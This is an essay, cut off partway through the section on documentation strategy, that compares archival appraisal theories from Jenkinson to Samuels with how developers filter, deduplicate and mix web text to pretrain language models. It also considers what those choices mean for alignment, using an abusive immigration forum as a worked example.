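# What archival appraisal theory teaches about curating pretraining data for alignment

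## Archives, pretraining corpora and how far they compare

Archival appraisal means judging which records are worth keeping, and for how long. Archivists have argued about how to do it for about a century, because governments, companies and families produce far more material than anyone can store, describe or search. The developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make similar choices. They gather text from a large part of the public web, discard most of it and train a model on what remains. Their choices affect what the model knows and can affect how it behaves.

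Archivists have long experience with what goes wrong when people choose which records to keep, and with how to account for those choices afterward. Whether that experience helps developers choose pretraining data depends on how similar the two jobs are.

### What an archive does

An archive collects the records of people or organizations and keeps them for others to consult. The oldest archives served governments, but companies, foundations, universities, towns and political movements now have them too. The US National Archives, which keeps the federal government's permanent records, describes an archives as a place to find "firsthand facts, data, and evidence" in letters, memos, photographs and other primary sources. While a library mostly buys books written for readers, an archive mostly holds things people made while doing something else, such as running an office or writing home from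 a war. Historians trust archives partly for that reason.

Appraisal is judging whether material is worth keeping, and for how long. Selection is acting on that judgment by keeping, discarding, weighting or adding material. Years can pass between the two. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Records Scheduling & Appraisal* (2020) mentions the paperwork for ordering supplies, which is useful only for a short time. Archivists and agency staff can agree on that in advance, and the agency destroys the paperwork when the time is up. Federal archivists call such records temporary, although some temporary records are kept for a very long time. Permanent records are valuable enough to justify the expense of keeping them forever, for instance as evidence of citizens' rights or of how the government reached an important decision.

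The National Archives gives three reasons for destroying records even though disks are now cheap: confidential information about individuals cannot leak from a destroyed file, storage still costs money, and a smaller collection is easier to search. Electronic records are also more fragile than paper, so somebody has to check periodically that they still open and convert them when their format becomes obsolete.

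A record's provenance is who made it, in the course of what activity, and who has held it since. A memo recommending an invasion is important evidence if it came from the defense minister's office, but a curiosity if a member of the public wrote the same words. So when records reach the National Archives, staff write short summaries of what they contain, which agency created them and why.

Archivists also use the term "archival silence" for the absence of people or events from the surviving record, whether by accident or by decision. *Lessons from Archives* (Jo and Gebru, 2020) gives a deliberate example, the Gestapo officers who burned their own files at the end of the Second World War to avoid prosecution. Its other example is that until the 1960s, traditional archives concentrated on the papers of governments and elites, and few archivists set out to record the lives of anyone else.

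### From crawl to corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text called a corpus. No existing collection is big enough, so developers assemble one, mostly from the web, through a fairly standard series of steps.

A pretraining corpus starts with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each. Few developers need to run their own crawl, because the non-profit Common Crawl publishes its crawls in batches called dumps. A crawl is already a selection, because it reaches only public web pages and misses private letters, most conversation and anything that nobody digitized.

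Next, software extracts the text. A saved page is largely code, menus and advertising, and the extractor is meant to keep only the prose. It also discards pictures and layout.

A small classifier then predicts the language of each document, and developers drop the languages they do not want. This can remove most of the documents. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German-first model for mobile phones, reports that 19.2 million of the 2.3 billion documents in a single dump, or 0.83 percent, passed the language filter.

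Next, hand-written rules reject documents that show countable signs of junk, such as heavy repetition or leftover page code. In the German-first pipeline, one round of document filtering removed 12.3 million of the 16 million documents that reached it, while a later profanity filter removed about 33,000. These counts exaggerate the difference because the profanity filter ran only on what the earlier steps had left, but the document filtering still shaped the corpus more.

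Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, which are common on the web. It cut the German-first collection roughly in half, from 3.6 million documents to 1.9 million. It removed about three quarters of the web pool used for *Olmo 3* (2025), a family of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI.

The remaining documents go through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that keeps documents scoring above a threshold. Many of these classifiers give higher scores to documents that resemble text developers already consider good, such as Wikipedia. Someone also has to choose the threshold, which greatly affects how much text is kept. In a separate count on one dump, the quality filter in *From Data to Device*, which uses a language model to score documents, kept 48 percent of the words at a threshold of 1, 17 percent at 2 and 4 percent at 3.

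Last, developers mix the sources, deciding how much web text to combine with code, academic papers and other material. They may upsample some kinds of text, making them more frequent in training than in the source. The main mix for *Olmo 3* holds 5.9 trillion tokens. The next stage, midtraining, is shorter and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. For Olmo 3, that mix holds 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the main mix's size, and combines the developers' best pretraining text with math and code problems, question answering and examples of following instructions. In post-training, which comes later, developers use example answers and preferences between answers to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

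Alignment is the degree to which a model acts as its developers and users intend and avoids harmful conduct. Developers do much of their deliberate work on it in post-training, by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. Pretraining also deserves attention because post-training starts from a model that has already learned, from trillions of tokens, how people write when they are helping, lying, explaining how to make a weapon or imagining a machine that turns on its makers. Post-training makes some of these patterns more likely to appear and others less likely, but it may not erase any of them. If a developer leaves certain text out of the pretraining data, the model might never acquire the pattern, and text that the developer adds might supply a better one for post-training to build on. However, a model trained without examples of abuse may be bad at recognizing it. Only experiments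 can settle which of these effects occurs.

### How much survives

The National Archives says that the government permanently keeps only 1 to 3 percent of the documents and materials it creates in the course of its business. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) reports that its English corpus, made from Common Crawl, amounts to 1.48 percent of the original data volume. This falls within the National Archives' range, but the figures for other corpora differ.

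| Material | Share kept | Unit | Point of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal records (National Archives) | 1–3% | documents and materials created in federal business | permanent preservation |
| English web text (*WanJuan-CC*) | 1.48% | original data volume | final dataset |
| Web pool (*Olmo 3*) | about 4% | web documents, 253 billion at the start | after rules and deduplication, before the topic and quality classifiers |
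| One dump, all languages (*From Data to Device*) | 0.08% | web documents | after deduplication |
| The same dump, counting only documents that passed the language filter | 9.7% | web documents | after deduplication |

The last two rows describe the same 1.9 million documents. A survival rate of 0.08 percent seems drastic and one of nearly 10 percent seems ordinary, but they differ only in the denominator. A federal record exists because an official did some government business, whereas a crawl fills up with spam, copies and pages in languages that the developers never wanted. When a developer deletes the second copy of a page, the only information lost is that somebody thought the page worth copying.

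The units also can't be converted into one another. A federal "record" can be a single memo or a thick case file, and the National Archives' percentage is an estimate. The web figures mostly count documents, while models train on tokens. If long documents pass the filters more often than short ones, a corpus could keep 4 percent of the documents but much more than 4 percent of the text.

So the closeness between 1.48 percent and "1 to 3" is mostly luck. The rates do support the more modest claim that archivists and corpus builders both keep only a small share of the material they could keep. A developer who publishes only a list of banned words and blocked sites has explained very little about a corpus, because most of the missing material was left out for other reasons.

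### Two versions of the comparison

Jo and Gebru turned to archives because they objected to how machine learning researchers collected data. Researchers were taking whatever text and photographs were easy to download, and nobody was responsible for judging whether the result was a good collection. Archives, they pointed out, have mission statements, full-time curators, codes of conduct with some means of enforcement, and standard forms of documentation. They described a scale of data collection from "laissez-faire" (taking whatever a web crawl returns) to "interventionist" (curators choose what to include), and added that no point on it suits every project.

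Jo and Gebru's most concrete example is the appraisal process at the Hoover archives, which collect material on the wars and revolutions of the twentieth century. Drawing on an April 2019 interview with archivists there, they describe four layers. A mission statement sets the topics, and a collection development policy specifies what to collect, what to leave alone and where to look. Committees handle both. A curator then appraises a particular body of material, asking whether it fits the mission, how rare it is, whether its provenance is authentic and what it might be worth to future generations. Finally, processors go through the folders or single documents, index them, and discard some as irrelevant or too private. Archivists record decisions throughout.

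This is one archive's account of its own routine, and it does not cover how often people at one layer overrule people at another. It is still useful because it separates decisions that a filtering pipeline combines. A developer who sets a quality threshold at 3 is deciding at once what the corpus is for, what kinds of text serve that purpose, and whether each document qualifies. At Hoover, different people would have made those decisions and recorded them separately.

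Jo and Gebru tried the approach on WebText, the corpus of 8 million documents on which OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had collected pages that Reddit users linked to in posts with at least three net upvotes. It blocked forums with sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content, and it removed Wikipedia to make the model's test results easier to interpret. Reddit's American users at the time were disproportionately young, male and urban. Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement describing WebText and its purpose. They drafted another for a companion dataset of English from people who seldom write online. Staff could gather it from community archives (collections that a group keeps about itself) and oral histories.

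WebText's vote threshold excluded nearly the entire web, so it is hard to accept their draft's description of the dataset as "completely non-interventionist" apart from that threshold and the removal of Wikipedia. The scale conflates how much a collector rejects with how closely a person supervises the rejection. WebText was extremely selective and barely supervised. Current pipelines are similar but larger. They discard at least nine in ten documents, and almost nobody looks at the discarded ones.

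Jo and Gebru concede that machine learning datasets tend to be larger than archival collections and that their proposals require money and time. After deduplication, the Olmo 3 web pool still held just under 10 billion documents. Glancing at one per second without a break would take a person about 310 years, so Hoover's folder-by-folder layer does not carry over. But archivists have long dealt with scale. The National Archives held the equivalent of 12.5 billion pages on paper and other traditional media in 2018, and federal archivists cope by judging types of records instead of single sheets. Hoover's upper layers carry over without much difficulty, since a mission statement takes no longer to write for a large collection than for a small one. A harder problem, which Jo and Gebru also raise, is that companies build many of these datasets for profit and have reasons to keep them secret.

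Jo and Gebru had asked what dataset builders should borrow from archives. Four years later, in *An archival perspective on pretraining data*, Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) argued that the builders already run archives of a sort. They call these "informal archives", meaning mixed collections of human material that mediate people's access to knowledge. A pretraining corpus has a name, a stable form and often a citation. Like an archive, it contains private and contested material, and it gains authority from the institutions behind it and from repeated use.

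On this view, a corpus matters apart from any model trained on it. Academic researchers made BookCorpus, for example, for a narrow project on sentence similarity. Google researchers reused it to train BERT, an influential early language model, and developers of later models used it too. Critics then found problematic content and probable copyright violations in the collection. Its creators no longer distribute it, but copies are still available elsewhere. An archivist would recognize the pattern of a small group's selection for one purpose becoming everyone's default source.

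Desai and colleagues also argue that filters which developers present as technical contain value judgments, and they compare four well-known corpora on this point. Many developers, for example, delete email addresses and phone numbers and consider privacy handled. This treats privacy as a property of certain strings of characters, so a forum post that describes somebody's illness, employer and home town passes through the filter. Desai and colleagues contrast this with deliberation in archives, where collectors and review boards discuss what the people in the records would expect. They acknowledge that the parallel is weak in places. Developers remove test questions from training text so that a model cannot score well by memorizing the answers, and archives have no close equivalent.

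This argument is persuasive partly because it uses the word "archive". A search engine's index is also a mixed collection through which people reach knowledge, but its engineers would not learn what to do from calling it an archive. The narrower claim is solid: corpus builders appraise, a few people do so for a great many users, and most of them publish little about their reasons. Neither work tests whether a corpus made by archival procedures produces a better model. Both are concerned with fairness, representation and privacy, and neither is mainly about alignment.

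### Where the likeness fails

Leaving a web page out of a corpus does not destroy it. A federal agency cannot reverse its decision to shred a temporary record, whereas a developer who drops a page can return to the same Common Crawl dump later with a less strict filter. This weakens the archival lessons that rest on irreversibility. US agencies, for example, must treat records as permanent until the Archivist of the United States approves a records schedule, which states which classes of records to keep permanently and when the agency may destroy the others. Requiring similar approval for every deletion from a corpus would protect very little.

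Websites close and authors edit their pages, so a corpus may turn out to hold the only surviving copy of a page, as Desai and colleagues note. Archivists use the word reappraisal for returning to an earlier decision and possibly reversing it. A developer can reappraise a stored corpus much more easily than it can revise a model already trained on that corpus. *Olmo 3* gives a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second on each GPU (the type of processor that does the training) for the larger of its two models. At that speed, the model's 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining take about 780,000 GPU-hours, or about a month on a thousand GPUs.

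A visitor to an archive can read an original letter with its date, signature and perhaps an archivist's note. A language model's user reads new text generated from patterns across billions of documents, and usually cannot tell which of them mattered. This difference undermines one of the archivist's best remedies for offensive material. Archivists who hold hateful colonial records often keep them and add a descriptive note, after consulting members of the groups that the records insult, and this works because the reader sees the note. In pretraining, a note can only have an effect if it is part of the training text, and developers would have to test whether that effect is the intended one.

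The same difference makes the archivist's principle that keeping a document does not endorse it less reliable for a pretraining corpus. A historian of a dictatorship needs its propaganda, and a copy in an archive does no harm to people who never request it. In a corpus, the propaganda shifts the model's predictions a little, and shifts them more if it appears more often. Archives have no real counterpart to upsampling, since photocopying a letter ten times does not make it better evidence. Archival theory therefore offers little direct help to a developer deciding whether a kind of text should make up 1 percent or 5 percent of the mix.

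Hoover's curators also count rarity in a collection's favor, while a classifier that rewards resemblance to Wikipedia may well penalize it. Archivists keep related records together, because a reply makes more sense next to the letter that prompted it. Corpus builders extract the text from its page, keep one copy of duplicated documents and shuffle the result. Most corpora include little or no information about where a document came from, which weakens every archival method that starts from the maker of a record. An archivist can judge a ministry's files by asking what the ministry did, but a developer may have only a web address to go on. Some of this is the developers' own doing, since they could store the address, crawl date and filter scores with each document using some extra disk space and no new theory.

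Finally, developers can test their choices about a corpus, whereas an archivist guesses what people will want to know in a hundred years and never learns whether the guess was right. The Olmo 3 developers could train small models, with up to a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on up to 100 billion tokens and see how a change in the data affected the scores. Models that small get many questions wrong whatever their training data, so the developers used a finer measure, the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. A lower value means the model gave the correct answer a higher probability. Developers who can measure the effects of their choices this way have less need of the archivist's arguments from principle about what future generations might value.

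The Olmo 3 developers built their test suite by grouping benchmarks that ranked 70 existing models similarly, then adjusting the groups by hand. The six resulting groups cover multiple-choice questions in science and technology, multiple-choice questions in other subjects, questions that need a written answer, math, code, and filling gaps in code. None of them measures whether a model deceives its user or helps with a crime, so the scores would not change if a developer added or removed text that affected only the model's conduct.

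## What archivists say should be kept, and who should decide

Developers can compare two corpora by their test scores, but somebody must first decide what the tests should measure. Archivists have no such tests, so they have spent the past century arguing directly about what makes a record worth keeping and who is entitled to judge. Their answers conflict, and each has a rough counterpart in how people build corpora.

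### Leave the choice to the people who made the records

Hilary Jenkinson of Britain's Public Record Office published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when archivists were facing the paperwork of the First World War. By one estimate, that paperwork was as bulky as everything the Office already held. Jenkinson thought archivists should not choose which records to keep.

*A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (Tschan, 2002) traces this view to Jenkinson's definition of an archive as documents that somebody drew up or used in the course of business and then kept for their own information. For example, a clerk files a letter so that the office can answer it next week. The letter may contain lies, but nobody wrote or kept it to mislead posterity, so it is impartial evidence in that limited sense. If an archivist later keeps only the interesting files, the collection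 also reflects the archivist's taste. Jenkinson trusted historians no more than archivists to make the selection, because their research would influence what they chose.

Jenkinson thought the office that made the records should decide which to discard, for its own business reasons, before the archive receives them. His "Golden Rule" was that the office should keep its papers complete and orderly enough for a successor to carry on the work if an accident killed the entire staff. The archivist could advise on filing but otherwise accepted whatever the office sent. Officials were also supposed to ignore that they were producing historical records, a condition that Tschan calls "somewhat troublesome". Late in his career Jenkinson accepted that selection for research was inevitable, but he still didn't think it was the archivist's job.

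One problem with this theory is that the creating office has interests too. The Gestapo was a creating office, and its officers burned files to avoid prosecution. Jenkinson's rule does not excuse them, since they were not clearing out papers they had finished with, but an archivist who sees only the surviving files can't always tell the difference. Ordinary offices also discard records for their own reasons. Cox (1994), in *The Documentation Strategy and Archival Appraisal Principles*, observes that organizations tend to keep records only as long as legal and financial obligations require, which leaves very few for the long term. Cox also cites the historian Daniel Boorstin, who thought that the most widely used documents were the most likely to disappear. An archivist who refuses to select therefore receives a collection that other people have already reduced, for reasons the archivist may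 never learn.

A developer who leaves web data unfiltered because filtering would introduce the developer's own bias is making Jenkinson's argument. But the crawl is already a selection, and it misses many pages that nobody links to. Jenkinson's case also depended on people writing for their own use, whereas most public web pages are written for an audience, and many are meant to sell something. The nearest thing online to his kind of archive is probably working text, such as bug reports or the pages where Wikipedia's editors argue over an article. Website owners do resemble his administrators in that they have their own reasons for deleting pages or asking crawlers to stay away.

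Jenkinson's suspicion of selectors who have a stake in the result applies more directly to training corpora. Developers choosing training text know which test scores they will report at launch and could favor text that raises them, just as a historian advising an archive could favor records useful for their next book.

One can share that suspicion and still want archivists to choose. *Who Selects*, guidance from IASA, the international association of sound archives, quotes the view that a historian's known involvement in selecting is "fatal to its impartiality". It then assigns selection to the archive's own staff, on the grounds that outsiders have "sectional interests".

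### Keep what researchers will use

Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, made selection the center of the archivist's work. By Tschan's account, the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as in its entire previous history. Jenkinson, whom Schellenberg called "an old fossil", described Schellenberg's ideas on selection as "dangerous".

In *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956), Schellenberg set out a scheme that American archivists still used decades later. A record has primary value for the office that made it, but this value usually runs out. It has secondary value if it is useful to anyone else, and only secondary value justifies keeping it permanently. Secondary value can be evidential, meaning that the record shows how an agency was organized and worked, or informational, meaning that it contains information about the people,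 things and events the agency dealt with. A pension office's rulebook has mostly evidential value, while its files on individual pensioners have mostly informational value.

To judge evidential value, an archivist has to understand the agency, and the best evidence usually comes from near the top of it. For informational value the source hardly matters. Schellenberg proposed three tests of the information itself:

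- Uniqueness: does any other source contain the same facts in as complete and usable a form?
- Form: is the information concentrated, and can an outsider use it? He gave chemists' notebooks as an example of records that usually fail.
- Importance: who needs it, and for what? He called this "the realm of the imponderable" and told archivists to apply the other two tests first.

The census shows how the tests work together. Published statistics answer most of scholars' questions about a population, so Schellenberg wondered whether the bulky original schedules were worth the space. He decided that those from 1790 to 1880 were worth keeping, because a scholar studying where an immigrant group settled might need its members' names, which the statistics omit.

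Schellenberg refused to turn any of this into exact standards. Records that seem worthless in one period may be valuable in the next, and a record too detailed for a national archive may suit a regional one. He thought complete consistency was undesirable as well as impossible, because archivists who judge differently will preserve different things and share the burden. Archivists still had to describe the records, compare them with every other source on the subject and, if they remained unsure, ask specialists. They also had to restrain the specialists, since any scholar with a little ingenuity can justify keeping almost anything. The National Archives followed this procedure with 65,000 cubic feet of accounting records from 1776 to 1900. Its staff reviewed them before it called in outside experts on military history, western history and public administration.

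Appraisal depends on guessing what researchers will want, and the guesses can be badly wrong. *Imponderable Matters* (Lockwood, 1990) describes the records of the US Cadet Nurse Corps, a Second World War program. In 1961 an appraiser at the National Archives judged most of them disposable, reasoning that researchers were unlikely to be interested in hundreds of individual cases. The appraiser also recommended keeping them until the nurses had died, so the files still existed in 1984, when a doctoral student asked about them. By then women's history was an established field. In 1988 the National Archives reappraised the files and made most of them permanent.

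Nobody can count the similar cases in which the records were destroyed. Lockwood points out that an appraiser in 1960 who wasn't thinking about women would probably not have mentioned them in the appraisal report, so a later reader cannot learn from it what the discarded files contained. Writing down the reasons for a decision is still worthwhile, but the document will have the same blind spots as the appraiser.

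Developers use a standard close to Schellenberg's informational value when they train small models on different data and keep whatever raises benchmark scores. They care little about the source as long as the text is useful. The order of work is similar too, since Schellenberg left importance until last and the Olmo 3 pipeline removes junk and duplicates before it applies classifiers for topic and quality.

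Developers can measure how useful text is instead of predicting it, but only for the tasks in their test suite. The suite serves the same purpose as Schellenberg's list of likely users, and he advised archivists not to keep records for unlikely users. Developers might therefore discard text that affects how a model treats a frightened user but not its math score, just as an archivist in 1961 might have discarded the nurses' files.

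The comparison is weaker in two other respects. Deduplication catches repeated wording, while Schellenberg's test of uniqueness is whether the same information exists anywhere else, which takes knowledge of the subject to judge. He also tolerated inconsistency on the assumption that archives would make different choices. If many developers begin with Common Crawl and favor pages that resemble Wikipedia, they will tend to drop the same pages.

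### Keep what people thought important at the time

Hans Booms, later president of West Germany's Federal Archives, wanted archivists to stop predicting what historians would need. He was also answering East German archivists, who claimed that only a socialist society could solve the problem of archival value. In *Society and the Formation of a Documentary Heritage*, Booms (1972) compared their official principles with earlier West German proposals and found that both ranked records by the function and position of the office that made them. He thought this rule failed in both countries because an office's rank does not establish what its files contain, and the work of government offices is only part of a society's life.

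Booms argued that archivists judge the value of records by standards they absorb from the society around them. Because they can't step outside that society, he asked them to adopt the standards of the people who were alive when the records were made. Archivists would study the published opinion of a period of five, ten or at most twenty years, discount its exaggerations, and work out which events, failures and disputes mattered to people then. They would write this up as a plan and look for the smallest set of documents that covered it. A team would draft the plan, and an advisory council with members from fields such as administration, science, the media and economics would criticize it. The plan would go into the archive, where later historians could examine the assumptions behind the selection.

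Booms recounted the plan's history in *Überlieferungsbildung*, a 1991 talk. Nobody in western Europe carried it out. The first published response he knew of reached him on the day he retired in 1989, in a volume compiled in his honor. Its author, a colleague at his own archive, rejected the idea completely. The East German archivists who had attacked him for years had secretly written a plan on his model, finished it in 1984 and classified it. They never used it to appraise any files. East German newspapers printed little except what the ruling party ordered, so their plan, which was based on published opinion, consisted largely of slogans. It called for a record of socialism's triumph in the late 1980s, when the economy was close to ruin.

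Booms had assumed that public opinion could develop freely, but published opinion comes only from people who are able to publish, and even a free press neglects many people. By 1991 he had reduced his plan to a chronicle of important dates and controversies, to be used alongside a study of which offices did what. He had also given up on the advisory council, because historians always favored the records most useful to their own research. He made an exception for the records of a communist regime, which he thought archivists should judge by the values of their own democratic society. That exception is hard to limit, because if a past society's values can be bad enough to set aside, someone in the present has to decide when they are.

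Jenkinson thought archivists could be neutral if they left the choice of records to others. Booms thought nobody could be neutral, and that the best an archivist could do was to gain some distance and write down their assumptions. His most telling evidence is a remark by an archivist from Dresden, who said that within a year and a half of the communist regime's collapse she had changed her mind about which records were important. Most of the appraisers Lockwood interviewed at the US National Archives agreed that their specialties influenced their judgments of historical value, and most also thought the institution was saving the right records. Similar training may well make colleagues' decisions consistent, but it gives them little chance of noticing what they have all overlooked.

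OpenAI used Reddit votes to choose the text in its WebText corpus. This crudely resembles Booms's method, since both rely on the judgment of people at the time. But an upvote shows that someone liked a link, not that an event mattered to society. Booms would have wanted someone to check what Reddit's disproportionately young, male users were ignoring.

Archivists and developers also have different purposes. Booms wanted a faithful picture of a past society, including its prejudices. He would have objected to a developer who ran a modern toxicity classifier (software that scores text for abuse) over newspapers from the 1930s and deleted the worst-scoring text. But people today will converse with a model trained on those newspapers, which gives its developer a reason, which an archivist lacks, to apply present standards.

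### Judge the source before the document

In Canada, Terry Cook and his colleagues also stopped finding Schellenberg's approach convincing, as Cook recounts in *Macroappraisal in Theory and Practice*. They developed macroappraisal, which means appraising the functions and institutions that produce records before looking at the records themselves. The National Archives of Canada had adopted it by 1991. According to a dictionary from the Society of American Archivists, archivists first analyze what an institution does, then decide which of its functions to document, and then look for records that document them. They decide which of those records to keep through a closer examination called microappraisal.

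An archivist assigned to a welfare department, for example, would first study how the department decides who receives benefits and how applicants can challenge a decision. The archivist would then find out which offices hold the best evidence of that process, and only after that open the files. Cook's criterion, as Tschan quotes it, is to identify society's most important structures, functions and makers of records, and the ways they interact. This can also favor offices lower in a hierarchy, because a local benefits office may reveal more about how a program works than the minister's office does. The archivist makes these decisions and, in Cook's view, must actively determine which records survive instead of waiting for them to arrive. In Canada, the archivist worked within official guidelines that Cook prepared and the head of the National Archives approved in October 2001.

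Critics replied that Cook had moved the problem without solving it. Tschan cites two of them. Terry Eastwood asked what a function was supposed to be important in relation to. Luciana Duranti argued that macroappraisal assumes good provenance means good content, so its users still judge content, though indirectly. Bailey (1997), in *From the Top Down*, examined four Canadian appraisals of health and welfare records and found both strengths and weaknesses in the method. Beaven (1999), in *Macro-Appraisal*, defends it as broad enough to accommodate rival theories. But if archivists with opposing ideas of value can all use macroappraisal, using it won't settle which of them is right.

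A developer who chooses whole sources, such as a code repository or a collection of academic papers, before looking at single documents works in a similar order. This approach is practical because a small team could study the few hundred largest websites in a corpus and find out who runs each one, what people do there and how it is moderated.

The resemblance weakens when the developer picks a source because the writing is good. An archivist using macroappraisal would start from what the writers are doing, such as diagnosing illness, settling a dispute or selling supplements. A web address is also a poor guide to function, since one platform may host both a support group for cancer patients and a market for stolen passwords. The archivist would often have to appraise units smaller than the site. Duranti's objection also applies, because a respectable newspaper's website may include its comment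 section.

### Count the costs and the consequences

None of these theories explains how archivists combine several considerations into one decision. Frank Boles and Julia Marks Young (1985) compared the process to a black box that takes in a mixture of values and produces a verdict. *Exploring the Black Box* tried to list what was inside.

Boles and Young began by disputing Schellenberg's premise that it was self-evident that an accountable government should keep some minimum of evidence about how it worked. They argued that this was a matter of law and policy, and cited the long political struggle to establish public archives as a sign of how little governments felt obliged to document themselves. The point also applies to developers, whose own filter code, thresholds and logs are the records with evidential value. A company can delete these whenever it likes unless a law, a contract or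 its own policy requires it to keep them.

Their model has 32 elements in three groups. Sixteen concern the value of the information, including who created the records, whether they duplicate others, what they contain and who would use them. Ten concern the costs of storing the records, putting them in order, conserving them and helping readers find things. The last six concern the consequences of the decision itself. An archive might keep everything from a university vice president because the goodwill is worth more than the shelf space. It might also decline an unusual collection because the next donor would expect the same treatment. Archivists had always known about such considerations but had seldom written them down.

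Boles and Young worked through 92 linear feet of letters, dated 1915 to 1959, from the office of the dean of Michigan's medical school. Archivists had hoped the letters would document one prominent dean's life, but there was a three-year gap at the worst possible point, and he rarely gave his opinions or motives. The collection instead held a run of letters from doctors selling their practices and from towns trying to attract a doctor, which described small-town medicine in unusual detail.

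Between half and two-thirds of the series was routine paper such as travel plans and vacation notices. Removing it letter by letter would be expensive, but leaving it in would force every later reader to search nearly letter by letter. The archive paid graduate students to do most of the weeding, which removed 50 of the series' 92 feet. The same calculation applies to a corpus, since a developer pays to filter it once but pays to train on any remaining junk in every run.

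The archivists had finished this job before Boles and Young devised the model, so the job illustrates the model but doesn't test it. The model also has no fixed weights for its 32 factors. Boles and Young warn against using it as a checklist or adding up the factors, and say that each archive's acquisition policy should determine what counts most. But they admit that most such policies are so open-ended that they amount to a "perpetual hunting license". An archivist using the model could therefore defend almost any decision after making it.

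Quality classifiers use exact weights and thresholds, but they score only features of the text. Developers weigh the cost of training, the risk of a lawsuit, bad publicity and the precedent for the next dataset separately, in discussions that outsiders don't see.

### One abusive forum

Suppose the members of a web forum argued about immigration from 2005 to 2020 and left 40 million posts, or about 2 billion tokens. The posts contain many slurs and some threats, but also first-hand accounts from border towns and long exchanges in which somebody changes their mind. Historians of the period would want them. Each theory implies different advice for a developer about including the posts in a pretraining corpus, and a different document for the developer to write.

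| Theory | Likely decision | What the developer would write down |
|---|---|---|
| Jenkinson | Take whatever the forum's owners kept, and trim nothing | Who held the copy, when the crawler made it, what the moderators had already deleted and why |
| Schellenberg | Keep the parts that no other source covers as well | The intended users, the other sources compared, the experts consulted |
| Booms | Keep it, abuse included, if the public of the time thought the dispute important | The plan for the period, the evidence of contemporary opinion, the advisers' criticisms |
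| Macroappraisal | Keep it if it had a significant role in public argument, then choose among its boards | What the forum was for, who ran and used it, why the developer preferred it to other forums |
| Boles and Young | Depends on the purpose of the corpus; probably keep a weeded version | The weight given to each factor, the costs, the likely objectors, the precedent |

Only Jenkinson forbids trimming. If a developer deletes the threats, the record will show a politer argument than the one that took place. But under his theory the developer must also accept whatever the moderators did. If they mostly deleted one side's posts, the forum was already slanted when it was crawled, and leaving it alone preserves the slant.

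Suppose the forum's arguments also appear, without the slurs, in newspaper letters and legislative debates. Under Schellenberg's test of uniqueness, this counts against keeping the forum. Booms could answer that the abuse was part of the event, especially if people at the time were worried about how immigration was being discussed online. But his method is hard to apply here because it is unclear whose opinion to consult. The members presumably thought their forum valuable, but many of the immigrants they insulted never posted there, so a developer who looked only at upvotes would miss their views.

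A developer following macroappraisal would assess each of the forum's boards separately, by its function. A moderated board where members share personal experiences has a different function from one where members coordinate harassment, even if a toxicity classifier gives some posts on each the same score. Duranti would add that someone still has to read a sample of posts from the moderated board.

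The compute needed for training hardly matters here. At the training speed reported for the larger Olmo 3 model, 2 billion tokens take about 280 GPU-hours, less than 0.04 percent of its pretraining. The consequences of the decision matter much more. The last group in Boles and Young's list covers how a decision affects the archive's procedures and its relations with donors, researchers and people named in the records. The list needs another entry for how the text affects a model's behavior. The forum might make a model more abusive, better at recognizing abuse, or both. A developer could train small models with and without it and test for both effects.

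That experiment bears on whether to train on the forum, while the archival theories are mostly about whether it should be kept. A developer can decide these questions separately by storing a copy, leaving it out of the training mix and recording why. Something similar happened by accident to the Cadet Nurse Corps files. An appraiser called most of them disposable, but they stayed in a records center for more than twenty years afterward, until somebody had a reason to ask for them.

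## Documentation strategy: planning what record should exist

In each of these theories, an appraiser chooses among records that already exist. In the 1980s a group of American archivists proposed starting earlier, by deciding what record of a subject ought to exist, comparing it with what did exist, and arranging for people to create some of what was missing. They called such a plan a documentation strategy. AI developers do something comparable when they decide what a model should learn and then write or generate text to teach it.

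### Samuels's proposal

Helen Samuels, who ran the archives at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made the best-known case for documentation strategy in *Who Controls the Past* (1986). She argued that no single archive could document a large modern undertaking such as the moon landing. NASA coordinated the work, MIT built the guidance system, and scientists at many universities and companies solved particular problems. Each institution kept its own papers for its own reasons. Archivists who choose separately may all keep the same reports, and all discard something that each assumes another archive has kept.

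A documentation strategy is a plan for recording an ongoing activity, issue or place. Archivists make it together with the people who create the records and the people who use them, and they revise it as circumstances change. The records stay with the institutions that made them. Samuels divided the work into four activities, which a strategy for the history of computers can illustrate:

1. Choose and define the topic. The planners settle which machine counts as the earliest, whether to include analog computers and other countries, and whether to cover social effects as well as technology.
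2. Choose advisers and a base. The advisers represent the makers and users of the records, and the base needs money, expertise and a long-term commitment.
3. Structure the inquiry and examine the available documentation. The planners study the topic's history, decide what information they need, and then judge how well notebooks, manuals, advertisements and the machines themselves supply it.
4. Select the records and find archives to take them. If no records of a chosen machine survive, the planners substitute another that meets the same criteria.

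Archivists who wanted to document a subject usually began by surveying the records that existed. In the third activity, Samuels wanted them to ask first "what should exist". The advisers might want a full record of every first-generation computer but only of a few important later ones. For many machines the technical reports and manuals would be enough, and the planners also had to decide which machines to leave undocumented.

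A survey can mislead even when it finds many records. *Improving Our Disposition* (Samuels, 1991) describes a survey at the State Historical Society of Wisconsin, whose staff believed they had rich holdings on religion. The collection was large, but the records came from only three denominations, and 90 percent of them were baptism and marriage records. They documented who married whom but very little about what anyone believed. A developer who counts the tokens in a corpus that mention ethics could make the same mistake, since a billion tokens of textbook definitions contain few examples of somebody admitting a serious error.

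Some activities leave no useful record. A university's files show how the curriculum changed but not much of what happened in the classroom, and a dance company's office papers do not show the dances. In such cases Samuels wanted archivists to arrange for interviews, photographs or film, although other people could do the recording.

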